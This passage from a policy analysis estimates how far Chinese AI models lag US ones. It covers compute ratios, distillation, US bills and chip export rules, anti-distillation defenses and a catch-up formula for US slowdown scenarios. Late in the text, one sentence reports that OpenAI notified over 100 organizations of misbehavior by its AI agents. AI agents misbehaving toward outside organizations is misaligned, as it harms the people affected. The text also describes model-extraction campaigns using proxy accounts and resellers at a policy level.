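| All compute in each country (RAND) | 6.4 | 8.7 months | 1.7 months |
| High-end compute in each country (Federal Reserve) | 5.3 | 7.8 months | 0.8 months |
| All AI chips in each country (AI Futures Project) | 5 | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |
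| One leading company in each country (Parrack) | 3.5 | 5.9 months | none |

With a ratio of five or six, compute would explain almost the whole lag, leaving little for distillation to explain. But national totals are probably the wrong comparison, because they include chips used for other work and don't show how much compute any one developer has. AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10%, while DeepSeek has barely 1%. OpenAI therefore has at least five to ten times as much as DeepSeek, and Google has an even larger lead. AI Futures Project also notes that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its compute in one project better than the US did.

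Parrack's ratio of 3.5 is harder to dismiss because it does compare single companies. It presumably reflects a large Chinese company such as Alibaba or ByteDance, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have built several of the country's best models, have much less. Still, the true ratio could easily be half of IFP's. Such errors have a fairly small effect on the total lead, which is almost ten months with a ratio of eight and just over 16 months with a ratio of 32. They have a much larger effect on the share due to distillation, which could be anywhere from about half the total to very little.

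How many months a doubling of compute is worth is also uncertain. It is worth 3.25 months only if the frontier advances as fast as it would if compute grew 13-fold every year. If better methods contribute a factor of 2.8, the central estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, then growth in actual compute has to contribute a factor of about 4.6. If either factor changed, a doubling would be worth a different number of months. For example, if progress slowed by half in both countries, the same 16-fold advantage would be worth 26 months, because Chinese developers would need twice as long to make the same progress.

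Each doubling also improves some skills more than others. In the R1 experiments, distillation saved far more compute on mathematics than on science questions. Progress was uneven over time too, speeding up sharply when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A formula based on a smooth average can describe the past reasonably well and still fail to predict the next such jump.

### Other estimates

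Most other estimates also put the lag without following at around a year, though they don't all remove the same advantages.

| Source | Lag with following | Lag without it | What China would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | 6.5 months | 13 months | Distillation |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months | All forms of following |
| Saif Khan | 3 to 6 months | Almost double | Distillation |
| Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months | Up to 9 months | Some distillation and rented chips |

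These are not four independent results. ChinaTalk starts from IFP's figure and adds a little for other kinds of following, such as buying training data after its price has fallen. The Hindustan Times, which carried Khan's estimate, identified him with the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, but IFP has also listed him as a fellow, so his estimate may rest on the same work. Tom's Hardware gives the lowest figure without attributing it to anyone, and describes a crackdown that would leave some following in place.

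ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 or 14 months may be too low by its own reasoning. It puts the true US lead at about nine months, two more than Epoch does, because American companies hold back finished models. Adding the 6.5 months or more that China gains by following would bring the total to more than 15. That is more than IFP expects from compute alone, so either the United States has other advantages, perhaps in talent, or China gains less from following than ChinaTalk assumes.

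America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag suggests its developers distill each new American model and release their own version a few months later. Without this, it says, the lead might be "far larger than seven months". But Epoch AI has a simpler explanation, that the ratio between US and Chinese compute has probably not changed much. Under IFP's formula, a constant ratio produces a constant lead whether or not anyone is copying.

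A year is a reasonable middle estimate of how far behind China would be without distillation. Nine or ten months would also fit the evidence if IFP has overstated the difference in compute.

### The case for Chinese innovation

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the blogger Beren (2026) argues that Chinese developers would not slow down substantially if they lost access to American models. He accepts that a stronger model's answers are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but he doesn't think they are the main driver of Chinese progress.

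Nathan Lambert also thinks distillation is mainly useful for giving a model its first reasoning habits, before large-scale reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says DeepSeek and others reportedly used a very small number of examples for reinforcement learning, enough for an experiment or to start an internal model. If this is right, answers from American models were most valuable in 2024 and early 2025, when Chinese developers had no good reasoning models of their own. Today they could start training a new model on answers from R1's successors or Kimi K3, but they would still lack examples of whatever the newest American models do better.

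DeepSeek's work is the best evidence that Chinese labs can make advances of their own. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with developing its own methods for coordinating swarms of AI agents. DeepSeek also invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. A model keeps a record of all the earlier text, and in a long conversation this record takes up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses the record, so the same chips can serve more users or handle longer texts.

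Epoch AI's rough estimate is that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, which by the same formula should have put it 10.8 months behind. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1, so it made up almost seven months, slightly more than IFP attributes to distillation. Yet the company says R1 did not learn by copying other models' answers. The comparison is loose, because the formula concerns developers' total compute, the estimate for o1 is speculative, and R1 matched o1 only on some tests. Still, it suggests that published ideas and good engineering can produce much of the gain that IFP attributes to distillation.

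R1 still followed a US advance, because o1 had shown DeepSeek that reasoning models worked. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, argues that most Chinese innovations help build products that imitate American ones. A source told its author that without the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars now. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has likewise said that Chinese breakthroughs have optimized AI models without developing their underlying principles. On this view, Chinese developers depend on the United States for research direction as well as training data, and estimates based on compute can't measure that dependence.

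### Would scarcity make Chinese developers more inventive?

Developers with few chips have a strong reason to look for ways to save compute. They may also take more chances, because a new idea that fails in a small training run loses less money. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run will prefer methods it trusts.

Ho considers these advantages in his essay for Epoch AI but thinks that having less compute is more likely to slow a developer's innovation than to speed it up. Developers with less compute can run fewer experiments, and a method that works on a small model often has to be tested at several larger sizes before anyone can rely on it. They also pay their staff less. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, produced the most important advances in language models, including the Transformer design that nearly all of them use, scaling laws (formulas that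 predict how performance improves with size and data) and reasoning models.

Chinese innovation can also be real and important without doing much to shorten the lag, because American developers can use published ideas such as multi-head latent attention too, and they have more chips to use them on. Ho does not rule out a large breakthrough changing this.

China has many able AI researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, measured by papers at the NeurIPS conference, are of Chinese origin, according to the Hindustan Times, though many of them work in the United States. 80,000 Hours observes that more and more of those who studied in China are staying there. If that continues, it could shift the balance of talent toward China over several years, but the researchers who stay will still need compute for their experiments.

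### Could China's own chips make up the difference?

Making more of its own chips would be the most direct way for China to reduce its disadvantage, but it can't make nearly enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed, very generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is making more chips and making them more powerful.

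IFP's estimate for 2026 is lower still. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites IFP figures equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips for US production and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei. Memory is a particular bottleneck. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contained Chinese-made memory, and the rest used stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

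Epoch AI is somewhat more positive about quality. Large training runs split work among thousands of chips that must exchange data quickly. Huawei's newer system for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, but the gap used to be much larger.

China's dependence on American chips may matter as much as what it learns from American models. If American chips supply two-thirds of China's AI compute, as 80,000 Hours expects by the end of 2027, losing them all would triple the US advantage from 16-fold to 48-fold. By the formula, that would add about five months, bringing the total lag without distillation to about 18 months. Anthropic considers a lag of 12 to 24 months possible if the United States and its allies close the loopholes in chip controls and stop distillation. Anthropic would benefit from both measures, but this calculation uses other people's estimates and falls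 in the middle of Anthropic's range.

### Can a follower overtake the leader?

The comparison with a water-skier assumes, with good reason, that following can bring China close to the United States but not past it. The leader keeps improving while the follower collects the leading model's answers and trains on them. The closer the follower gets, the less it can learn from the stronger model, and once the two are level, the follower has to find the next improvement itself.

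Leading Chinese executives have expressed similar concerns. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality. Zhang Yiming acted on the same worry when he banned distillation at ByteDance in July 2026. According to AI Under Heaven, the ban covered every model ByteDance didn't build itself.

That worry may not have been his only motive. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The ban also wasn't entirely new, since ByteDance had prohibited distillation of closed models in 2023, after using OpenAI's products to do it. If its staff obeyed the earlier policy, the company has spent three years without the main advantage that IFP's estimate describes. The gap between ByteDance and Chinese competitors that do distill would then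 be a useful measure of how much distillation helps. But Zhang's reported remarks don't include a figure for that gap, and differences in strategy and talent would complicate the comparison.

A follower can overtake the leader in some skills. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a platform where people compare models' answers. A developer can learn the basics of a skill from a stronger model, then surpass that model by devoting more of its own training to the skill. But Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third overall in July, and by mid-September it had dropped to ninth behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times.

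AI Under Heaven warns that if a Chinese developer could distill a model that could improve itself, China would never need to copy the United States again. Researchers at Chinese AI companies are more doubtful, telling the Hindustan Times that self-improvement may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. Compute would also matter, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model to do research. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of US to Chinese chips stays the same.

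There would be strong evidence against the claim if a Chinese model took the lead on a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and kept it after the next round of American releases. The same would be true if an advance on the scale of reasoning models appeared first in China and American developers hurried to reproduce it. Neither has happened so far.

A third test concerns the value of distillation. If American companies managed to stop most of it and Chinese models were still only six or seven months behind a year later, IFP's estimate would be much too high, and Beren's view that Chinese developers can manage without American models would look much stronger.

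## Can the United States keep its advances from reaching China?

The United States can make its advances slower and more expensive to copy, but it can't keep them from reaching China. No measure taken in 2026 does much about published research or the knowledge researchers take to a new job. Washington and the companies have instead focused on restricting access to American models and chips.

### What Washington has done about distillation

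The White House first responded formally on April 23, 2026, with memorandum NSTM-4 from its Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office found that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill US frontier models, according to CNAS's quotations from the memorandum. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that these campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

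Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the US government promised to encourage US developers to share information with each other, help them detect unauthorized extraction, and work with them to hold the culprits accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from an American think tank, argues that these promises need specific accountability mechanisms and that policy should address the link between distillation and chip access.

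NSTM-4 also named no companies (Defense One, 2026). Trump was due to meet Xi three weeks later, which may explain the caution. By September, the FBI and two other agencies had named six Chinese developers.

The House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would add penalties for model theft. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill's original text defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Training that the model's owner permits is exempt.

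A company that distills a model rarely discloses its purpose, so the bill would let officials infer it from evidence such as the number and timing of requests, coordination between accounts, and any match with the development schedule of another model. Anthropic relied on similar evidence when it accused Chinese companies of distillation.

Officials would have 180 days after enactment to determine who had carried out attacks, and the State Department would publish the names. Within 210 days, an interagency committee would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports to companies on it. That vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment was complete, so a company that stopped by then could avoid it. The president could also freeze offenders' American assets, but the bill does not require this.

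The committee later amended the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the amended version would cost $35 million through 2031, require the equivalent of five full-time employees, and affect very few additional people and entities. The bill could still matter, because Anthropic's accusations involve only seven companies.

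A more serious weakness is that the Entity List may not stop distillation. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing or online access to a model as an item covered by its export rules. A blacklisted developer might therefore lose access to American goods but still be allowed to use these services from American companies. CNAS wants the president to use emergency economic powers to prohibit such services directly.

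On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass H.R. 8283, which was not yet law. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A milder bill from October would have NIST, the government's standards agency, work with companies on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. That bill has gone to a House committee.

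Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but the United States does not seem to have imposed any on the accused developers. Hansen was still calling for the government to blacklist them in November. Diplomacy has not achieved much more. Chinese officials discussed distillation with the Commerce Department in Chengdu that month but made no concrete commitments.

### The new limit on rented chips

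The government has acted more forcefully on chips. On November 16, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on "remote access", which means using chips in someone else's data center. The rule took effect three days later. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

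A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, which counts linked data centers together, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power in US export rules. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

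DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800 chips, which have about the same computing power as H100s. Under this limit, with 750 such chips, that run would take about five months. Pre-training DeepSeek V4 Pro took roughly three times as much computation, so it would take more than 14 months on the same chips. The limit would still allow MiniMax's reinforcement learning run for its M1 model, which used only 512 chips for three weeks.

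Chinese companies can therefore keep renting enough compute for small experiments and some post-training without their supplier needing a license, but they can't rent enough in one place to pre-train a new frontier model in a reasonable time. The restriction is more severe than these examples suggest, because developers use most of their compute for experiments and also need chips to serve customers.

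The rule covers chips that data centers already have. An operator needs authorization before it starts using them to give a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also covers firms that train models for Chinese companies, according to the law firm Katten's guide, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

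Suppliers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file reports.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bill has passed the House but has not become law. The bureau described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

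The same rule formally ended a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had never enforced the control, and requiring an export license does little to prevent theft, so ending it probably makes little practical difference.

### The chip bills before Congress

Congress may soon write tougher restrictions into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott approved attaching three bills to the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three bills now have a good chance of becoming law.

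- The AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. This would also help settle the doubts about the November rule.
- The Chip Security Act would require ways to track advanced chips, so that officials could tell if someone had diverted them.
- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt US restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

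The details of the first two bills could still change before the final vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure. Since then, lawmakers have become angry about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on November 23.

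These three bills would leave a Chinese developer with less computing power to train on an American model's answers, but would not stop it from collecting them. A separate bill, H.R. 8283, concerns distillation.

### How companies protect their models

American developers try to hide the material that is most useful for training and to identify customers who collect answers in bulk. To find them, developers check each account's requests, where those requests come from, who pays for the account and how its behavior changes. Developers can also charge for requests that their models refuse, so anyone who tries thousands of versions of a forbidden request pays for every failure.

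OpenAI claims that the recovery rate for its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If this is right, distillers have lost most of their access to a very valuable kind of training text. But a low rate shows only that a defense works against the methods the company measured. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, says DeepSeek is now struggling because models' reasoning is hidden, which gives some outside support to the idea that hiding it hurts Chinese developers.

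Anthropic claims a 90 to 99% reduction in the data that others harvest from its models, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7% of revenue. Ten times as much data gets through at 90% as at 99%. In September, Anthropic disclosed about 190 million exchanges. A 90% reduction from that level would leave 19 million, more than the 16 million that caused alarm in February, while a 99% reduction would leave about 2 million.

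Anthropic also can't count campaigns it fails to notice, so its figure may be too optimistic. And distillers could send fewer requests but choose them more carefully, so the value of the data they collect may fall less than the amount. The companies' figures are good reason to think distillation has become harder, but they don't show how much worse Chinese models will be as a result.

At Anthropic's summer revenue of $65 billion a year, a cost of 5 to 7% is about $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion, roughly the combined annualized revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (about $4.1 billion). Anthropic may be willing to pay this much because cheap imitations threaten its future sales, but a smaller developer might not.

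### Why the copying continues

One company's defenses are of limited use if a distiller can get similar answers from another company's model. Chinese developers don't depend on any single American model, and the second- or third-best one may still be stronger than their own. Anthropic bears the whole burden of protecting Claude, but how much this helps preserve the US lead depends partly on what its competitors do.

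Resellers hide distillers among their many ordinary customers, and blocking accounts doesn't necessarily put a reseller out of business. CNAS found one that lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses.

Many customers also reach American models through cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. The platform then sees the requests, while the model's developer may see little or nothing. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and Amazon guarantees that it won't share users' requests with the companies that made the models. Anyone looking for a large campaign may therefore see only a small part of it. The platforms also have less reason to protect one developer's lead, because they sell access to many models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

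OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to find these campaigns, but companies are cautious because they worry about antitrust rules and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS suggests that companies exchange digital fingerprints of suspicious requests, which would let them recognize matching activity without revealing what customers wrote. Technology companies already use a similar system to find terrorist material. CNAS also wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that such sharing is legal, which would take little effort and wouldn't need a new law.

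Some leakage is unavoidable because a company can hide a programming agent's reasoning but must still give customers the agent's work. The problem will probably grow for developers as customers use AI for longer and more valuable tasks.

### Early signs that the restrictions are working

Late in 2026, several reports suggested that Chinese developers were having trouble. Citing Reuters, Tom's Hardware says Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centers now have spare capacity, which one would expect if Chinese companies were renting less.

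The best-known forecast, from the same article, is that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The article doesn't explain where that figure comes from. It starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open models were three to six months behind in September. A nine-month lag would be a large increase from that estimate, but a small one from the six to eight months in the more reliable measurements of 2026.

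The latest measured lag, six to seven months for GLM 5.3 according to Epoch AI, is still in the usual range. But it is too early to expect these measures to have much effect on released models. A new training run may take about three months, and Anthropic described its stronger defenses only in October. Companies that already rent chips have until February before the new rule fully applies to them. So the Chinese models released in November were probably trained largely under the old conditions.

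Better evidence should come in the spring and summer of 2027. If Chinese developers' new models are nine or ten months behind on Epoch's index, and stay that far behind over several releases, the restrictions are probably having an effect. Even then, it will be hard to tell how much of the lag comes from fewer chips and how much from less distillation. This matters to Congress, which is about to legislate on chips but not on distillation, although limiting either would give American developers more time if they chose to slow down.

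### What the restrictions cost

Measures that make a model harder to copy also hurt honest customers. Hiding a model's full reasoning makes it harder for users to find the mistake behind a wrong answer, and safety researchers lose a useful record of how the model behaves. Systems that detect bulk requests may flag a university that sends thousands of similar questions for an experiment. Charging for refused requests is unfair to anyone whose harmless request the model refuses by mistake.

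H.R. 8283 exempts authorized training, which is meant to protect legitimate research, but companies decide what is authorized through their terms of service. As introduced, the bill applies to any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, even one from a friendly country. A European researcher who broke OpenAI's terms by training a small model on the answers of OpenAI's models could technically fall under it. Officials would be unlikely to sanction that researcher, but the possibility could still discourage research.

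Chip companies lose sales, though the three bills may have a limited effect on Nvidia's. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia did earn $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has more to lose because it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

A more serious objection is that restrictions push China to become independent. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares the chip bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way, which hurt the American industry. He fears that customers will likewise turn to Chinese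 chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

Huawei's growth shows this danger is real, but export controls are only one possible cause of that growth. China wanted its own chip industry before the recent restrictions, and would still want one if it could buy American chips. The comparison with satellites is also imperfect, because manufacturers in other countries could make good satellites without American help, whereas Huawei can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and its chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running models.

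The restrictions could therefore speed up China's drive for independence and still hold its AI developers back for several years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how important those years are. Someone who expects decisive advances in AI before 2030 has less reason to worry about a stronger Huawei in the 2030s than someone who expects a long commercial competition.

Limits on distillation carry a similar risk. Developers that can no longer copy the answers of American models will have to invest more in their own data and reinforcement learning, and some may become better at original research. In the short run, though, they will have to pay for work they used to get cheaply.

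### Selling chips when every month counts

The administration's chip policy is hard to reconcile with its argument against slowing down. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. Four weeks later, David Sacks, who had recently left the White House, warned that the US lead was so short that every month mattered.

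None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped selling H200s to China. The approvals may therefore have done very little to shorten the US lead. But they show what the administration was willing to risk. Doubling Chinese developers' compute would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months according to the Institute for Progress's formula, more than twice the length of the delay that Anthropic announced in November. The number of chips approved was more than 1,000 times the amount that now triggers the license requirement for rented computing.

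Relations with Beijing seem to explain part of this. In November Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions involving Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides of the dispute between Lutnick and Bessent. Preserving a trade truce is a reasonable goal, but pursuing it means the administration does not always put the length of the US lead first.

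Supporters of chip sales can answer that the sales strengthen the United States in the long run by paying for American research and keeping foreign customers on American technology, which may be worth more than a few months' lead. Amodei's case for pacing is similar, since he would also give up some time now for a benefit he considers more important. The two policies could differ in what the country would lose and gain, but someone who accepts the argument for selling chips can't consistently reject pacing just because the United States would lose a few months.

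## If US developers slowed down, would China overtake them?

China probably wouldn't overtake the United States if US developers worked at half their usual speed for a year. If US developers stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would probably catch up in about nine to 13 months. Both estimates depend on how fast China could advance without new American work to learn from, and nobody has measured that.

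Many opponents of a US slowdown assume that the speed of China's AI progress doesn't depend on what happens in the United States. Each month of US delay would then shorten the US lead by a month. 80,000 Hours puts China's lag at six and a half months, so on this assumption Chinese developers would catch up six and a half months after US developers stopped.

The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, which rests on the opposite assumption, that China advances only by following the US. If so, a US slowdown would narrow the gap, but China would never pass the latest American model, and the US would stay ahead.

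Today's lag can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part obtained from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. A US slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to distill, but they would keep their smuggled chips, so an estimate of the gap after a slowdown should count those chips with the homegrown part.

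### A formula for catching up

A formula from economics can combine the two assumptions. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 that a country behind the technological frontier catches up faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy. With an extra term for China's own progress, their idea becomes:

change in the gap each month = u − h − k × g

- g is the gap, in months of progress at the normal US speed.
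- u is the speed of US developers, where 1 is normal.
- h is the speed China could manage on its own.
- k is the share of the gap that Chinese developers close each month by following.

This is an illustration, not a published forecast. It assumes the gap holds steady at 6.5 months when the US advances at normal speed, so 1 − h must equal 6.5 × k. If China could manage half the normal US speed on its own (h = 0.5), k is 0.5 ÷ 6.5, or 0.077. If it could manage only a fifth (h = 0.2), k is 0.123.

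If US developers now halve their speed and h is 0.5, China's own progress matches US progress, and the gap shrinks only through following. After six months, the gap is 6.5 × e^(−0.077 × 6), or 4.1 months. The table gives results for other values of h, with the two simple assumptions in the top and bottom rows.

| China's own speed (h) | Gap after 6 months at half US speed | After 12 months | After 24 months | Time to parity if the US stops |
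|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 months | 0.5 months | China 5.5 months ahead | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 4.1 months | 2.6 months | 1.0 month | 9 months |
| 0.2 | 4.4 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 months | 13 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 3.8 months | 3.3 months | never |

How much China depends on the United States makes little difference in a short slowdown. After six months at half speed, the gap is between 3.5 and 4.5 months in every row. After two years, the US is either still ahead or well behind, depending on the row.

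Under this formula, the United States can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as China could on its own. A full stop meets this condition only if China can make no progress by itself.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models would be 13 months behind American ones without distillation. If that is right and US developers stopped entirely, Chinese developers working on their own at their present speed would match the last American model in about 13 months. They would get there sooner by distilling it.

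US companies could also make their models harder to copy while slowing down. If they halved their speed and cut following by 90%, with h at 0.5, the gap would still be 6.2 months after six months and 5.9 after a year. But a 90% cut is very optimistic, because the reduction Anthropic claims covers only its own models. According to ChinaTalk, researchers have even trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions. If companies cut following by only half, the gap would be 5.2 months after six months.

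The formula leaves out a great deal. It treats h as fixed, although Beijing might spend more on AI if it saw a chance to take the lead, and Chinese developers might spend less if they had trouble raising money. It treats following as smooth, although a developer needs a new training run to benefit from much of what it has collected. It also uses one number for all skills, although their lags are very different and China could take the lead in coding while still well behind in cyberattacks.

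Even the speed of US development is hard to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September podcast discussion, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If so, officials would have trouble telling whether companies were working at half speed.

### Limits on compute and research methods

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, companies accept limits on their compute or on their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it, because compute has diminishing returns.

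The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead US developers would lose by using less compute. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, they would lose 3.25 months by giving up half their compute, and their entire 6.5-month lead by giving up three-quarters. The loss would happen only once if their compute then grew as fast as before. A fixed cap on compute would be more dangerous, because the US would lose another 3.25 months each time Chinese developers doubled theirs.

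Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, is more optimistic. He would cap the compute that companies spend on research but let them keep selling AI. He estimates that a leading US company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't run every experiment at once. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a company that halved its research compute would keep about 71% of its speed. With h at 0.5, the catch-up formula gives a gap of 4.2 months after a year.

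By the same estimate, a US company with models no better than its Chinese counterpart's could do research just as fast with less than a third of its compute. Parrack suggests using much of the rest for safety and security, or for deploying AI. He calculates that if China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left over as China. This assumes that all US research together uses no more compute than China's. If four US companies each used that much, the US would have 14 times as much left over. That would still be a very large advantage in running AI systems, but for some uses it wouldn't make up for having worse models.

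Parrack also questions whether working at full speed is faster. By his account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and the company had to notify more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its AI agents. A more careful company might avoid some of these setbacks, but careful companies have failed runs too, and it isn't clear how many of OpenAI's problems came from haste. Pacing may therefore delay a company less than a simple calculation suggests, though it could still cause some delay.

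Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models against theft, which could suddenly eliminate the US lead. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, says US developers are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government and would probably need official help.

### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Most US AI safety laws require much less of developers than pacing would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These laws would mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers, report what they find and protect whistleblowers.

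Alexander estimates that two nonprofits that run similar tests have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He rounds up to $25 million for a company doing the work itself and compares this with a guess of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delays would bring the total closer to 1%, and he allows another 1% for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking.

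If the US started with ten times China's compute, a 2% cost would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times, a loss of about three days by the Institute for Progress's figures. The estimate is rough, but even if the cost were ten times as high, the US would lose only about a month. By comparison, Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection that allowing sales of advanced chips to China could reduce US newly added compute from between ten and 30 times China's to about twice China's.

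Judging by these numbers, testing and disclosure needn't reduce the US lead much. That only partly addresses David Sacks's warning about a "DMV for AI", because an agency with a long line of models awaiting approval could cause delays that have little to do with the price of a test. Alexander also wrote before Amodei proposed waiting periods and a power to halt training, both of which would reduce the lead more.

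### Holding models back from the public

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, US companies keep building better models but wait longer to release them. If following US models saves Chinese developers six months, and US companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap between US and Chinese models would probably stay the same and might widen.

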